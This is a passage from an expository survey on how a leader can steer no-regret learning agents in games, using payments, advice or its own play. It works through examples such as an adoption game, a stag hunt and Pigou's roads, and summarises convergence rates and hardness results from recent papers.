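Monderer and Tennenholtz warn that followers might collude to collect the promised money. In the server example, if both users choose the fast server, user 1 gets 13 and user 2 gets 3. User 1 could give user 2 a payment of 4 to do this, leaving them with 9 and 7 instead of 6 and 4, and the leader would have to pay 10. Smaller promises remove the temptation. The leader needs to promise only 1.01 to user 1 and 4.01 to user 2, and then the users can't raise their combined payoff above the 10 they get at the target.

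Accidental failures can also oblige the leader to pay refunds. If Cal intends to adopt but something goes wrong, the leader owes Ana and Ben 0.51 each. If each person fails independently 1% of the time, the expected cost is about 0.03, far below the 2.02 for different subsidies. In the 101-person game, 24 people could fail to adopt before the leader owed anyone a refund.

Finally, the followers must avoid dominated choices. This is a weaker assumption than that they will reach an equilibrium, but they still have to understand the promises. Followers who learn by trial and error may trigger payments before their choices settle, so a promise that is free in theory may cost something at first.

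### Finding the cheapest scheme

For a single target, the leader can easily compute the price formula by checking what each follower could gain from each alternative. Choosing the target can be harder. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2018) studies games in which people have their own favourite options but also benefit from making the same choice as others. With more than two options, finding the outcome with the highest total welfare is NP-hard.

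If the leader knows the best outcome, the cost of making it stable can be bounded. An algorithm finds an outcome in which no player can more than double their payoff by switching. If that outcome achieves 30% of the best possible welfare, payments of the same amount are enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium. This bound doesn't account for the possibility that the players choose another equilibrium. But by Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, the same budget would also rule out the other equilibria if payments could depend on everyone's choices.

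A leader may be happy with any of several outcomes. Suppose the new payment system comes in two compatible versions, and the leader wants everyone to adopt either one. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for when the leader can guarantee such a set of outcomes for free. Each follower has a list of acceptable choices. For every choice that isn't on a follower's list, some choice on it must do at least as well, whatever the others choose from their lists. The two versions pass because adopting either one is better than staying out when everyone else adopts. If each list contains only one choice, the test is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

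A set passes if the leader can keep the followers inside it without paying, whichever of its outcomes they choose. The theorem omits this last condition, but its proof depends on it. Without it, any set containing a Nash equilibrium would count as free, because the leader could steer everyone to that equilibrium.

Checking a given set is easy, but the leader may have to search a large acceptable set for a smaller subset that passes the check. Chen and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard even with two players and a budget of zero. Finding the cheapest scheme is still NP-hard in games where each player has only two choices and is affected by only three others.

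Chen and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the problem is also NP-hard with two players. In this version, the promises must rule out every unacceptable choice while leaving all the acceptable ones undominated, so that followers keep as much freedom as possible. Monderer and Tennenholtz had hoped this version would be easier, but their algorithm for it does not always find the cheapest scheme.

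They also repair a later algorithm for small games. The algorithm tries every way of matching each unacceptable choice with an acceptable one that will dominate it. A player with three acceptable and ten unacceptable choices has 59,049 possible matchings, and two such players have about 3.5 billion combinations of matchings. The repair works only if the leader can make each acceptable choice the best response to a different unacceptable combination of the other players' choices.

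## What does it cost to steer followers who learn by repetition?

Promises that cost the leader nothing when followers reason about them can become expensive when followers learn by trial and error. Such followers may also never settle on the target if some other choice has done just as well so far. Zhang and colleagues calculate the cost of steering such followers in their paper on no-regret learners.

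### Payments and the directness gap

In the model, the followers play the same game for T rounds. In each round, the leader sets a payment of zero or more for each follower and each possible outcome. The leader knows the game but not how the followers learn. It knows only that their total regret, with payments counted as part of their payoffs, stays below a bound R(T) that grows more slowly than T.

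The leader wants the average payment per round to shrink to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. It also wants the followers' behaviour to become indistinguishable from the target. Zhang and colleagues measure how far behaviour is from the target with the directness gap, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often the outcome occurred and how often it would occur if everyone played the target. If the followers play the target in 90 rounds out of 100, the target outcome occurs 10 percentage points too rarely and other outcomes occur 10 points too often in total, so the gap is 0.2. The largest possible gap is 2.

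A leader can face two kinds of budget. A per-round budget caps what it can pay a follower in any one round, and a total budget caps the sum over all rounds.

### A small bonus and a large promise

Suppose that everyone moves once per round, that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and that the target is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The leader pays a follower:

- nothing if the follower doesn't play its part in the target
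- a small bonus α if the follower and everyone else play their parts
- 1 + α if the follower plays its part and someone else doesn't

These are Monderer and Tennenholtz's free promises with a bonus added. The promises alone ensure that playing the target is never worse than deviating, and the bonus makes it better by at least α, whatever the others do.

So in every round in which a follower deviates, it earns at least α less than it would have earned by always playing the target. If it deviates in D rounds, its regret is at least αD, which means that D can't exceed R(T)/α. Write r for the average regret per round, R(T)/T. Each follower then deviates in at most a share r/α of the rounds, and with n followers, someone deviates in at most a share nr/α. This gives two bounds:

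- Directness gap: at most 2nr/α
- Average payment to each follower: at most α + nr/α

A larger bonus gets the followers to comply sooner but costs more in every round they comply. The payment bound is lowest when its two terms are equal, at α = √(nr), and both bounds are then 2√(nr). Many learning algorithms keep total regret to about √T, so r is about T^(−1/2) and both bounds shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4).

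With two followers whose total regret is at most √T, the numbers are:

| Rounds | Bonus α | Bound on average payment and on gap | Bound on total paid to each follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 89,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 2.8 million |

The average cost falls slowly, while the total keeps rising in proportion to T^(3/4). These are upper bounds for one scheme. Zhang and colleagues don't prove that every scheme must cost this much, so a better one may exist.

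### Why no fixed total budget is enough

The leader's total spending has to keep growing to some extent. Zhang and colleagues prove this using a coordination game in which two followers start at the worse equilibrium and the leader can spend at most B in total.

After an initial period, these followers play the bad equilibrium in every round where the leader's offers leave it an equilibrium. The leader can change that only by offering a follower a substantial payment to deviate. When the leader does so, the followers choose an outcome that makes the leader pay more than 0.5, which can happen at most 2B times before the budget runs out. The followers may act against their own interests in those rounds, but a no-regret learner can make a fixed number of mistakes over a long horizon. In all other rounds they play an equilibrium, which adds no regret. Once the budget runs out, they play the bad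 equilibrium forever.

The theorem shows that no single budget works for every horizon, but a leader that knows the horizon in advance can still set aside enough money for it.

### The temporary subsidy in the adoption game

This seems to contradict the adoption game, where the leader can stop paying once a temporary subsidy has moved people to full adoption. The two cases differ in what the leader knows about the followers.

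Suppose the leader knows that people switch as soon as they gain by it. When a share x has adopted, a subsidy of just over 1.5 − 2x makes adopting worthwhile. The leader pays this to each adopter and stops once adoption has just passed 75%. Averaged over the whole population, the cost at any moment is about x(1.5 − 2x) per head, which peaks at about 0.28 when x = 0.375. If adoption rises by one percentage point a day, the whole campaign costs about 14 per head.

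The cost depends heavily on how fast followers respond. Under the replicator equation, the share of adopters, x, grows at the rate x(1 − x)m, where m is the advantage of adopting over not adopting. If adoption starts at 1% and the leader holds m constant by setting the subsidy at 1.5 − 2x + m, reaching 75% takes 5.7/m units of time and costs 0.79/m + 1.38 per head.

| Advantage m | Time to reach 75% | Highest cost at any moment, per head | Total cost per head |
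|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 569 | 0.29 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 57 | 0.32 | 9.3 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.78 | 2.2 |

The subsidy that looks cheapest each day costs by far the most in total, because the leader must keep paying early adopters while everyone else slowly catches up. Starting with fewer adopters lengthens the wait but adds little to the total cost, since almost nobody collects the subsidy at first.

The replicator equation is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret algorithm in which a learner shifts probability toward choices that have had high payoffs so far. These followers are therefore no-regret learners too. The leader can stop paying them because it knows their learning rule and can predict that they will keep adopting.

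A leader that knows only that its followers have no regret can't predict this. Suppose all 101 people stop adopting the day after the subsidy ends. None of them has regret, because anyone who had kept adopting alone would have lost 1.5 a day. Such a mass retreat would be strange, and few leaders need to plan for it. The impossibility result concerns what a leader can guarantee against every no-regret learner, so it doesn't predict what most learners will do.

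Even with so little knowledge, the leader can do better in the adoption game than the general T^(3/4) bound. The general scheme needs a bonus because a follower might be indifferent between the target and another action, but at full adoption each person would lose 0.5 by dropping out. The leader can therefore replace the bonus with a refund of 2 − 2x to each adopter, where x is the share of the others who adopt. An adopter then always nets 0.5, and the refund is zero when everyone adopts.

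A follower now loses 0.5 in each round they don't adopt, so a follower with average regret r fails to adopt in at most a fraction 2r of rounds. The average refund is therefore at most 4r per round. If total regret over T rounds is at most √T, the leader pays each follower at most 4√T, which is 400 over 10,000 rounds and 4,000 over a million. The total still grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but the upper bound on the average refund falls from 0.04 to 0.004 per round.

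### When the leader sees only what happened

In a game with several stages, a strategy includes plans for situations that may never arise. If the leader can see these plans, it can use much the same method. It pays each follower a bonus for playing the target, plus an amount that makes the follower's choices affect its payoff as they would if everyone else had played the target. Zhang and colleagues show that no payment then needs to exceed 3 in any round, and that the T^(−1/4) rate still holds.

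Usually, though, a leader sees only the moves that players actually made, called the path of play. In that case, Zhang and colleagues prove, no fixed cap on payments per round works for every game. Their example is a version of the stag hunt, a coordination game in which hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or settle for a hare.

Suppose there are ten hunters. In each round, chance either picks one hunter to hunt alone or sends out the whole group, and all eleven possibilities are equally likely. The hunters choose Stag or Hare without knowing which has happened:

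- A hunter who is alone gets 0.5 for Hare and 0 for Stag.
- In a group hunt, the hunters choose one after another, beginning with one picked at random. The first to choose Hare ends the hunt, and nobody gets anything. If all choose Stag, each gets 1.

Everyone choosing Stag and everyone choosing Hare are both equilibria, but Hare pays half as much on average. To draw a hunter away from Hare, the leader must make up for the 0.5 that the hunter loses by choosing Stag when alone. The leader could pay 0.5 to any lone hunter who chooses Stag, but it would have to keep paying forever, because lone hunters also choose Stag in the good equilibrium.

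The alternative is to pay a hunter who chooses Stag in a group hunt when the next hunter chooses Hare. That never happens at the target, so the payment would cost nothing once the hunters get there. But while the others are choosing Hare, a hunter can earn it only when going first in a group hunt, which happens a tenth as often as hunting alone. The payment must therefore be ten times as large, or 5. With n hunters it must be n/2, so any fixed cap is too low if there are enough hunters.

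Steering is still possible if the cap can grow with the horizon T. If everyone has followed the target along the path of play, the leader pays each follower a small bonus α. If someone has deviated, the leader pays a large sum P to each follower who hasn't. The bonus shrinks as T^(−1/8), and P grows as T^(1/8).

This doesn't make the target a dominant choice, which complicates the proof. Each follower's incentives match those at the target only once the others are close to it. Zhang and colleagues address this by showing that if P is large enough, followers will rarely miss a chance to be on the path when somebody else deviates.

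The guarantee is useful only over an enormous number of rounds. In a game with 100 possible endings and followers whose regret is at most √T, the theorem applies once α has fallen to 1, which takes about 6.6 trillion rounds. At that point P is 800, and the bound on the average payment is 2, twice the highest payoff in the game. Zhang and colleagues did not try to keep these constants small, so the real cost may be far lower.

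Two published tables give different rates for this case because they cover different quantities. The theorem in the March 2026 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper shows that average payments shrink at T^(−1/8) and the directness gap at T^(−1/4). The summary table in that version gives a single rate for both quantities, so it lists the slower one, T^(−1/8). Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, credit the 2024 conference version with T^(−1/4) because their table covers only the directness gap.

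| What the leader sees and knows | Average payment | Directness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full plans, and the target | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
| Full plans, but must find the best target while steering | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| Only the path of play, and the target | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |
| Only the path of play, and must find the best target while steering | T^(−1/8) | T^(−1/4) |

Cutting a bound to a tenth of its size takes 10,000 times as many rounds if it shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/4), a million times as many at T^(−1/6) and 100 million times as many at T^(−1/8).

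The last row of the table is Yorulmaz and Başar's result, which leaves out logarithmic factors and holds with high probability. Zhang and colleagues left this case open for games with several stages. The new method works even if the leader doesn't know the followers' payoffs. But it assumes more about the followers, who must have no regret within each context the leader announces, such as "test round" and "steering round".

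### Targets that involve randomness

So far the target has specified a definite action for each follower. If it requires followers to randomise, payments alone may not steer them to it. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two followers each choose A or B. Each gains 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't, while a third party loses 10 whenever they match. If they always match, the three get a total of −8. If both followers toss a coin, the expected total is −5, the best of any equilibrium.

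The leader can't achieve this with payments that shrink to zero. A follower tosses a coin only when it is indifferent, so if it begins to favour A, it has no incentive to return to the coin. Followers who match on A in every round have no regret. To make a mismatch stable, the leader would have to pay each of them at least 2 every time, because each could gain that much by switching to match the other.

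The leader can solve this problem with advice, as in Monderer and Tennenholtz's work. It makes the random draws itself, privately recommends an action to each follower, and pays a bonus for obeying. The leader can then treat following the advice like any other target without randomness. The same method lets the leader steer followers to correlated equilibria, in which the advice to different followers can be linked.

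### Paying for ever

All these methods require the target to be an equilibrium, with or without advice. For other targets, the average payment can't shrink to zero. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum that the leader must keep paying in every round.

A lasting payment may still be worth making. Keeping both suspects silent in the prisoner's dilemma costs the gang boss 2 per arrest, so a boss who gains 3 from their silence comes out 1 ahead each time. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore let the leader maximise what it gains minus what it pays. Their benchmark is the most the leader can net with advice and payments that leave no follower better off disobeying. They prove that against some no-regret learners, the leader can't beat this benchmark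 in the long run, even if it knows the game exactly. They also give a method that approaches the benchmark against any no-regret learners, with a shortfall that shrinks at a rate of T^(−1/4), even if the leader has to learn the followers' payoffs first.

### Experiments with learning algorithms

Zhang and colleagues tested the path-of-play method on four standard games:

- three-player Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker
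- Sheriff, in which a smuggler may load an illegal item worth 5 and offer bribes, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect
- Battleship on a two-by-two grid, with two shots for each player
- a ridesharing game, in which two drivers compete for passengers on a small road map

The followers were copies of CFR+, a no-regret algorithm widely used for poker. The leader computed the best equilibrium in advance, gave advice and made no payments in the first ten rounds. The theorem's values for α and P are extreme, so Zhang and colleagues instead fixed P and adjusted α according to how far the followers were from the target.

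In most cases, a P of 8 or less was enough to bring the followers to the exact equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. The experiments used four values of P in each game, the largest eight times the smallest. Larger values made the followers converge faster but cost the leader more. The results suggest that the theoretical bounds are very pessimistic for small games like these. They are weaker evidence about no-regret learners in general, because the followers used CFR+, which wasn't designed to exploit the leader as the followers in the impossibility proofs were.

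Yorulmaz and Başar ran their method 20 times on a two-player stag hunt and 10 times on two-player Kuhn poker, with the leader working out what to recommend as it went along. In the stag hunt, the followers began to obey after the first few updates, and from then on the leader paid only the shrinking bonus. The leader took much longer to find the right target. At first it recommended Stag and Hare about equally often, and the followers played that mixture.

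### Very large populations

The bounds for small games grow with the number of followers, so they are of little use for a city of a million people. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) studies the same problem in mean-field games. It measures success by two quantities, each summed over all rounds. The steering gap is the difference between the leader's best achievable utility and its actual utility, and the steering cost is the average payment per follower.

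The analysis begins with followers who have no preferences of their own. The leader pays more for actions that too few followers take and less for those that too many take. For example, if the leader wants 60% of drivers on route 1 and 40% on route 2, but the actual split is 70 to 30, the target share minus the actual share is −0.1 for route 1 and 0.1 for route 2. Adding 0.1 to both, so that neither is negative, gives payments of 0 and 0.2.

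Drivers now earn 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 on average. A driver who had randomised in the target proportions would have expected to earn 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The difference of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the actual and target shares, 0.1² + 0.1². This holds for any split, so the drivers' total regret limits the sum of the squared distances over all T rounds. If that sum is at most R, the sum of the distances is at most √(TR). With 10,000 rounds and a total regret of 100, the average distance is at most 0.1.

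The payments shrink as the population approaches the target, so the same argument limits the steering cost. If regret is about √T, both the gap and the cost grow as T^(3/4). Their per-round averages shrink as T^(−1/4), the same rate as in small games, but here the bounds don't depend on the number of followers. If the followers can reach an equilibrium in every round, total regret stays constant and the per-round rate improves to T^(−1/2).

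Widmer and colleagues extend this to a leader that doesn't know how actions move people between states, and so doesn't know which distributions are possible. The leader steers people toward a target rule of behaviour and revises the target as it learns from what happens. The gap and cost remain of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Because the target changes, the followers must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, not only over the whole period. Otherwise a follower that did unusually well early could ignore a new target for a long time and still have no regret overall.

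The cost is much higher when followers have preferences of their own. In Widmer and colleagues' method, the leader first cancels these preferences by paying each follower the difference between the highest possible reward and the reward from the follower's own choice. Every choice is then equally attractive, and the leader can steer as before. The extra payments for steering still shrink to zero on average, but the cancelling payments don't. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and followers earn 0.6 at the target, the leader pays each of them 0.4 at every step, even if the target is already an equilibrium. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of offsetting followers' preferences might be cheaper.

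## Can a leader steer by its own play, without paying anyone?

A leader that plays in the game can steer followers who learn from experience. It doesn't have to pay them, but it may have to accept losses along the way.

Suppose a leader and one learner play the adoption game repeatedly. Adopting gives the learner 0.5 if the leader also adopts and −1.5 if the leader doesn't. The learner starts by adopting with probability 10% and adjusts by the replicator equation. If the leader always adopts, the learner's probability reaches 75% after 6.6 units of time. Until then the leader loses by adopting, about 4.8 in total. It earns this back over the next 12 units of time, and eventually both players get close to 0.5 per unit of time instead of 0.

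Both players gain here because they want the same thing. A leader with other goals can use the same influence at the learner's expense.

### How the learners choose

Many learning algorithms belong to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader, or FTRL. The "leader" in this name is the action with the best record so far, and has nothing to do with the leader that steers. The learner keeps a score Sₐ for each action a, which is the total payoff that action would have earned up to now. It then chooses its probabilities x as follows:

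x = the probabilities that maximise Σₐ xₐSₐ − h(x)

The sum favours actions with high scores. The function h, called the regulariser, typically penalises concentrating on a few actions, which stops the learner from jumping to whichever action is slightly ahead. One standard choice of h gives multiplicative weights, whose continuous-time form is the replicator equation.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the best x unchanged. In the adoption game, the score for adopting, relative to the score for not adopting, rises by 0.5 per unit of time while the leader adopts and falls by 1.5 per unit of time while the leader doesn't.

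### Which states one learner can be steered to

Zhang, Du and Dong ask when a leader can move FTRL learners from any set of probabilities to any other, using only its own strategy. They consider interior states, in which every action has a positive probability, because learners such as those in the replicator equation never completely drop an action in finite time. With one learner, the leader can reach every interior state exactly when two conditions hold:

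- The leader has a neutralising strategy that uses all its actions. This is a mix of actions that gives every action of the learner the same expected payoff.
- The leader's actions can change the score differences in every independent direction. If the learner has n actions, there are n − 1 independent differences. The matrix of the learner's payoffs, with one column for each action of the leader, must therefore have rank n − 1 after the average of each column has been subtracted from it.

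The first condition is needed because a player can't choose an action with negative probability, whereas an outside regulator can push in either direction. If some mix of all the leader's actions makes their effects cancel, the leader can undo the effect of any one action by playing the others. The second condition resembles the rank tests for outside regulators. Together, the conditions imply that the leader needs at least as many actions as the learner.

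| Game | Neutralising strategy | Rank (needed) | Every interior state reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption game, one learner | adopt with probability 75% | 1 (1) | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | each action with probability 1/3 | 2 (2) | yes |
| Modified rock-paper-scissors | rock 2/3, scissors 1/3, never paper | 2 (2) | no |
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 1 (1) | no |

The adoption game with one learner is a two-action coordination game, and the neutralising probability is the tipping threshold. The leader can raise the learner's probability of adopting by adopting more than 75% of the time, and lower it by adopting less often than that.

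In the prisoner's dilemma, confessing always earns the learner more than refusing, so the score for confessing pulls ahead whatever the leader does. The leader can slow the learner's move toward confession but can't reverse it.

The modified rock-paper-scissors game is Zhang, Du and Dong's own example of failure. It follows the usual rules, except that the learner gets 3 instead of 0 when both players choose scissors. The only neutralising strategy leaves out paper, so the leader can't undo the effect of playing paper. The learner's combined score for paper and scissors, minus twice its score for rock, rises by 3 whenever the leader plays paper and otherwise stays the same. If the learner uses multiplicative weights and starts by playing each action a third of the time, the leader can never get it to play rock more often than that.

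### Why several learners are harder to steer

Each learner's payoffs now depend on the other learners as well as on the leader, so the same move by the leader can have different effects at different times. Zhang, Du and Dong give two sets of conditions, either of which is enough for the leader to reach any interior state, but they don't show that either set is necessary.

The first set requires a strategy that uses all the leader's actions and leaves every learner indifferent, whatever the other learners are doing. It also requires a more general rank condition, which counts the directions the leader can create by alternating its actions as well as those it can push in directly. In one example, a leader with three actions faces three learners with two actions each, so it must control three probabilities with only two independent pushes. It can apply the first push, then the second, then undo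 the first and then the second. This returns the first two learners almost to where they began but shifts the third, because the third's payoffs depended on what the other two were doing at each step. Similarly, a driver parallel parks by combining forward, backward and turning movements to shift the car sideways.

The adoption game shows how hard the indifference condition is to meet. Suppose Ana leads and Ben and Cal learn. Ben's expected payoff from adopting is Ana's probability of adopting plus Cal's, minus 1.5. To keep Ben indifferent, Ana would have to change her probability whenever Cal's changed, so no single strategy of hers works throughout.

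Ana lacks full control in this game. If Ben and Cal each adopt less than 50% of the time, adopting loses them money even when Ana always adopts, and both drift away from it. If both adopt more than 50% of the time, she can bring them close to full adoption by always adopting. One committed player has much less influence in a large population. In the 101-person game, a committed player adds only 0.02 to what each other person gains by adopting.

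The second set of conditions keeps a similar rank condition but allows the learners to drift when the leader plays all its actions equally often, as long as the drift always brings them back to where they started. In Zhang, Du and Dong's example, two learners play a game whose payoffs depend on the leader's action. When the leader mixes its three actions equally, the game becomes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. Learners who follow the replicator equation then cycle, and the leader can use the cycle to help bring them to any interior state.

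### Reaching a state and staying there

Like an outside regulator, the leader may reach a state it can't hold. With one learner, however, the neutralising strategy stops the score differences from changing, so the leader can hold the learner at any interior state. In the adoption game, the leader can hold the learner at 90% adoption by adopting 75% of the time.

Keeping a learner at a fixed strategy can mean giving up profit. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors learner plays rock 90% of the time and each other action 5% of the time. The leader can keep it there by playing each action a third of the time, which earns 0 on average. Playing paper would earn 0.85 per round at first, but it would also teach the learner to play scissors.

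In the matching pennies example, the leader can hold the learners at only some of the states it can reach. To hold them at a target, it needs a mix of its own actions that leaves both learners indifferent there. Such a mix exists only if the first learner plays its first action at least 5/12 of the time and the second plays its first action at most 7/12 of the time. The leader can bring these probabilities to 20% and 80%, for example, but the learners will then move on. Reaching a state briefly may still be enough for some purposes, such as getting traffic off a road for an hour.

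### Earning the Stackelberg payoff

Most research on playing against learners is about how much the leader can earn. The natural benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get by committing to one strategy, possibly randomized, when the follower best-responds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why a leader can get at least this much from any no-regret learner. If the leader plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round, the learner comes to play its best response.

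A leader can earn much less than it planned if its strategy leaves the learner indifferent between actions. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) uses a game in which both players choose A or B and the learner gets 1 for matching the leader. The leader gets nothing for choosing A. For choosing B, it gets 1 if the learner chooses A and a small amount, say 0.1, if the learner chooses B. The leader therefore wants to play B as often as it can while still getting the learner to play A. If it plays each action half the time and the learner chooses A, it earns 0.5 on average, the Stackelberg value. But the learner is then indifferent and might choose B, which would leave the leader with 0.05.

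The leader can play A with probability 0.5 + d instead. This lowers its payoff by d per round, and the learner loses 2d whenever it chooses B. A learner whose total regret is at most R can therefore choose B in at most R/(2d) rounds. A larger d reduces the leader's payoff more each round but lets the learner choose B in fewer rounds. With the best choice of d, the leader's total shortfall over T rounds is proportional to √(TR). If R is about √T, the average shortfall shrinks as T^(−1/4), the same rate as several of the payment schemes. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that the leader can't improve on this rate in general.

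### How a learner without regret can still lose

Some learners let the leader earn much more than the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this in 2019 for mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. Multiplicative weights is one of them. Hartline gives a simplified version of their proof, using a game with these payoffs (the leader's first, and with the small bonus in the top left set here to 0.1):

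| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But a follower who expects Down will choose Middle, and no fixed strategy earns the leader more than 0. Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest score so far:

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns |
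|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 |

In the first half, the leader gives Middle such a bad record that the learner avoids it until the end, even after it becomes the best choice. If the leader had played Up throughout, it would have earned 0 and the learner 100. A mean-based learner shifts more gradually between actions, but the leader can still earn well above 0 per round.

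The learner has no regret in the usual sense, because it earned 0 and no single action held throughout would have earned more. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, attribute this weakness to such algorithms' memory, which can keep the learner's choices far from its current best response.

A repeated sale can be even worse for the learner. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) describes a result by Braverman and colleagues in which a seller faces a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can change its auction over time to take essentially all the value created by the trade, some of which a strategic buyer would have kept.

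### Learning rules that resist manipulation

Swap regret is a stricter test of a learner's record. It measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. In the 1,000-round example, replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner 450 more, so its swap regret is large.

Deng and colleagues also proved that if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the leader can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Low swap regret means that each action is close to a best response to the leader's average play in the rounds where the learner chose it. The leader could have committed to that average and got almost the same result, so it can't have earned much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds.

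Learners can get this protection by using a standard method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. But the protection can take a long time to work. In another of Hartline's examples, the Stackelberg value is 0, yet the leader can earn 0.5 per round while the learner's average swap regret is only 0.005. In games with private information or several stages, learners need even stronger rules.

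In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent lasting exploitation. The leader's total payoff can exceed what it could guarantee against any opponent by at most the learner's total regret. The leader can still gain something extra, but the average extra payoff per round shrinks to zero. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives the leader's best strategy against replicator learners in these games.

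### How hard it is to find the best plan

A leader that knows the game can compute its Stackelberg strategy quickly. Finding the most profitable sequence of moves against a learner is much harder, because each move changes how the learner will respond later. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved this for a learner that uses multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a sequence whose average payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best possible, even if the leader knows the learner's rule exactly.

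*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to leaders that can randomise. It takes a hard problem, finding a large set of points in a network with no two connected, and turns it into a game. For each point, the leader can activate an action that makes the learner willing to do something profitable for the leader, then collect the profit until the learner loses interest. If the leader activates two connected points, another action becomes more attractive to the learner and cuts off the profit. To earn a lot, the leader therefore has to find a large set of unconnected points.

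These results don't protect learners much in practice. They concern the hardest games, and the gap in Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's proof is at most about 0.02 per round when the leader's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A leader may easily find a profitable plan, even if it isn't close to the best one. Researchers have also found efficient strategies for particular settings, including auctions and contracts.

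### When the leader doesn't know the learner's payoffs

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that a leader can't guarantee the Stackelberg value if it knows only its own payoffs and that it faces a no-regret learner. They use the matching game above, plus a second game in which the leader's payoffs are the same but the learner always prefers B. In the second game, the leader does best by playing B, which earns it 0.1.

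Suppose the learner plays B from the start. In the second game, this is its best choice, and a leader that does well there must respond by playing B in almost every round. But the leader can't tell from what it sees whether it is in that game or the matching game. If it is in the matching game, the learner matches almost every time and so has almost no regret, while the leader earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5.

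Testing the learner by playing A more often wouldn't help the leader. The learner can keep playing B through a short test and lose little, while a test that took up a fixed share of the rounds would make the leader lose too much in the second game. The learner also needs to protect itself against other leaders, so it switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the leader plays A too often.

The leader can succeed if it has a little more information. It doesn't need the learner's exact payoffs, only a good estimate of which action the learner will prefer against each of the leader's strategies. It can then choose a strategy slightly inside the region where the learner prefers the action it wants. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give two cases in which the leader can learn enough by experimenting first:

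- Both players have two actions, and the learner always moves toward whatever would have done better against the leader's last strategy. The leader tries a mix, sees which way the learner moves, and halves the range in which the learner's point of indifference could lie. Ten trials narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range.
- The learner uses mirror ascent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights, and the leader knows its regulariser and step sizes. The leader plays each of its actions in turn and works out the learner's payoff differences from how far its probabilities move. If the movements are noisy, it repeats the test and takes an average.

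The adoption game illustrates the second method. Suppose the learner uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 1 and starts at 50%. If the leader adopts once, the learner's probability rises to 62%, from which the leader can infer a payoff difference of 0.5. If the leader doesn't adopt, the probability falls to 18%, which implies a difference of −1.5. The leader can calculate the 75% threshold from these two differences. With noisy movements and typical learners, the theorem allows the leader's average shortfall to shrink as T^(−1/4), so having to learn the payoffs doesn't slow the rate. This assumes the leader can see the learner's probabilities. A leader that saw only the learner's actions would need many more observations.

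Learning can take far longer if the leader can't infer the payoffs from small movements. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) constructs games in which finding the Stackelberg strategy takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner. To see the learner's best response to a new action, the leader must play that action until it dominates the learner's history. If each test doubles the length of the history, 20 tests take about a million rounds. A learner with no swap regret responds much sooner, so the leader can find its Stackelberg strategy efficiently but can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run.

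Unlike these learners, a patient buyer may refuse a high price to bring it down. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, note that if such a buyer has a fixed private valuation, a seller can't do better than offer the best one-round price every time. But they show that pricing is unusual in this respect. In randomly generated games, the chance that a leader can gain by learning about a fully strategic follower approaches 100% as the number of possible follower types grows.

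## How many followers must be controlled or won over first?

A single committed player has little influence in a large population, but a leader can gain more by controlling many members or winning them over first. How many it needs depends on whether followers avoid crowded choices, as drivers do, or prefer popular ones.

### Directing part of the traffic

The economist Pigou described a case of two roads between the same towns. One always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of the traffic using it. The second road is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it, and everyone travels for an hour. An even split would cut the average to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 hours.

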